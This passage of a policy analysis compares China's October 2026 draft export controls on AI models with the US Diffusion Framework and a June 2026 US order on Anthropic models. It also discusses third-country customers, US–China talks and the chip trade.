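The United States has no single equivalent of the Chinese catalogue for AI models. The table compares the October draft with the two American measures that most resemble it.

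| | China's October draft | US Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | US order on Anthropic (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is controlled | 23 AI technologies, including large models above set thresholds | Advanced chips and the weights of some closed models | Two named models |
| Hosted access | Outside the controls | Use through an API not covered | Forbidden to all foreign nationals |
| Weights | Licence needed for restricted models; automatic for open releases; published weights exempt | Licence needed for many exports; published weights exempt | Not the main issue, since Anthropic keeps its weights private |
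| Does the country matter? | Not for the thresholds; easier terms for WAICO members | Yes, three groups of countries | No, all foreigners treated alike |
| Who decides | Ministry of Commerce, with the science ministry | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Legal status in early December 2026 | Draft, with registration already required | Withdrawn before it took full effect | Lifted after several weeks |

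### Is China copying the United States?

The July talks immediately drew comparisons with US controls. Hsiao's *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* (2026) said that Chinese restrictions would "mirror recent moves in Washington". China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026), summarising Reuters, said that China, like the US, now treated the most advanced AI as a critical national asset.

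The timing seems to support this, since the Chinese meetings took place in the month before 7 July and the American order came on 12 June. Officials in both countries also cited concerns about models that could help attack computer systems.

However, the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Drafting began in the first half of 2026, according to 玉渊谭天, so it may have started before the June order. If so, the order can't have given officials the idea, though it may have encouraged them to continue. They had also used the same catalogue to protect TikTok's algorithm six years earlier.

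The text of the draft is better evidence of copying, but the likely model is the withdrawn 2025 framework. Both set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, exempt published weights and do not restrict API use. Both also lift controls on models that are no longer exceptional, which the American framework did by comparing closed models with the best open one and the Chinese draft does through its top-ten criterion. Chinese officials could have reached some of these rules independently, because it makes little sense to control files that anyone can download, but they are less likely to have chosen exactly the same computing threshold by chance.

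The US order in June cut off a programmer in Lagos or Berlin from Fable 5 overnight, even though no weights had moved, whereas the Chinese draft would let the same programmer keep using ERNIE 5.0 through an API. Companies could plan for the Chinese rules because the ministries published them and asked for comments. CEPA points out that the US order came without warning or a transition period.

China AI Dispatch also sees a difference in motive, in that the United States wanted to deny China a capability, while China, as a supplier, would not want to give away something the world depends on. This account fits the American chip controls well, but not the June order, which applied to British and Japanese nationals as much as to Chinese ones. It also overstates how much the world depends on Chinese models, since most customers could switch to another supplier.

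### Are the Chinese rules neutral?

To support its claim that China's rules are neutral, 玉渊谭天 contrasts them with the US Diffusion Framework and with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive for an alliance of democracies that would control the AI supply chain.

The account also argues that many institutions could check whether a model is dangerous, not only the few companies that can build one. Training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, but testing it for dangers costs far less, and anyone can test an open-weight model. This is a good argument for independent testing, but it doesn't support the draft's thresholds, because a regulator can't determine from a model's parameter count whether it can write a computer virus.

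The preference for WAICO members is one reason to doubt that the system as a whole is neutral, but there are others. Officials can see the destination on the registration form, and the published rules don't stop them from refusing an ordinary licence because of where the customer is. Other Chinese controls, such as the August 2026 restrictions on drone-related exports to the United States, openly single out one country.

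The American examples are also incomplete. The Diffusion Framework did treat countries differently, but by October 2026 it had been defunct for more than a year. The June order, which the account omits, treated all foreigners alike, whether an ally's hospital or a rival's army, which is one reason it made allies so angry. A rule that distinguishes between countries may seem less fair but do less harm to most of them.

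### Countries that buy from both

The June shutdown immediately led European politicians to call for AI sovereignty, meaning AI that no foreign government can switch off. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), they included Gabriel Attal, a centrist candidate for the French presidency, and the right-wing politicians Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. Business groups and campaigners joined them.

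The IAPP analysis rejects the idea that Washington had used a "kill switch" against Europe, because the models were also unavailable in the United States. Better relations might prevent another shutdown if US officials had wanted to punish Europe. But if they used export law because they had no other tool, another safety scare could lead to the same result, however friendly the French government is.

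The shutdown also gave Chinese companies an opportunity. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days, and Chinese state media presented the two events as a contrast between American restriction and Chinese openness, according to the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026). The commentary appeared on 7 July, the same day Reuters reported that Beijing was discussing its own restrictions.

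This episode is also an argument against the curtain. Whichever country closes its models first sends customers to the other, so each has a commercial reason to stay open while its rival does. Customers in third countries can protect themselves by using models from both. A French company that runs Claude as its main model and keeps a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 in reserve would have had some disruption in June but kept operating.

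The protection is weaker if China and the United States both restrict access at the same time. This could happen because both governments worry about cyberattacks, and one serious attack carried out with AI could lead both to restrict their strongest models within weeks. European customers would still have the weights they had already downloaded, American open-weight models and models from European developers such as the French company Mistral. They could continue most of their work, but would fall behind in work that depends on the newest models. Running more models in Europe would also require more chips, and American companies design nearly all the best ones.

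Third countries also face pressure to choose sides. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a State Department-led coalition to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. China has its own group, WAICO. Washington has reportedly warned the countries that signed its AI Opportunity Statement that they can't belong to both, since "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026). The commentary adds that neither group is a settled bloc yet. The phrase "silicon curtain" would fit third countries better if the groups became blocs whose members had to buy from their own side.

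### Talks and trade between the rivals

The two governments kept talking throughout these disputes. In July, MacCarthy argued that both sides should welcome the planned US–China dialogue on AI as a way out of an escalating conflict. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, was less hopeful and saw the dialogue as a sign that the rivalry was changing, because both governments were tightening their control of frontier models at the same time. The dialogue began in September. On 20 October, China's commerce ministry protested against the ban on DeepSeek but still urged Washington to make good use of the dialogue.

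Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also spoke of an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but the written statements did not include it, according to Voice of America. Neither account suggests that the leaders agreed to relax export controls.

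Talks alone are weak evidence against a silicon curtain, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms treaties for decades while the iron curtain stood. But the comparison with the iron curtain fails on trade, because those two countries bought little of each other's technology. American companies send a large share of their OpenRouter traffic to Chinese models, and Harvey and Cursor have built products on Kimi. According to the Chinese ministry's statement, nearly 200 American start-ups asked their government not to cut off Chinese open-weight models.

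China still wants American hardware. In the week Reuters reported the talks about restricting models, Chinese industry was seeking permission to buy a limited number of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to China AI Dispatch. Some chips also arrive illegally. According to Faisal, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told US senators on 3 December that he believed computers with his company's chips were being smuggled.

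This trade could shrink if Washington tightens its controls again. According to Rhodium Group, the American debate centres on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. If officials come to believe that a small lead could grow quickly this way, they will have a stronger reason to keep both chips and models from China, whatever Beijing does with its catalogue.
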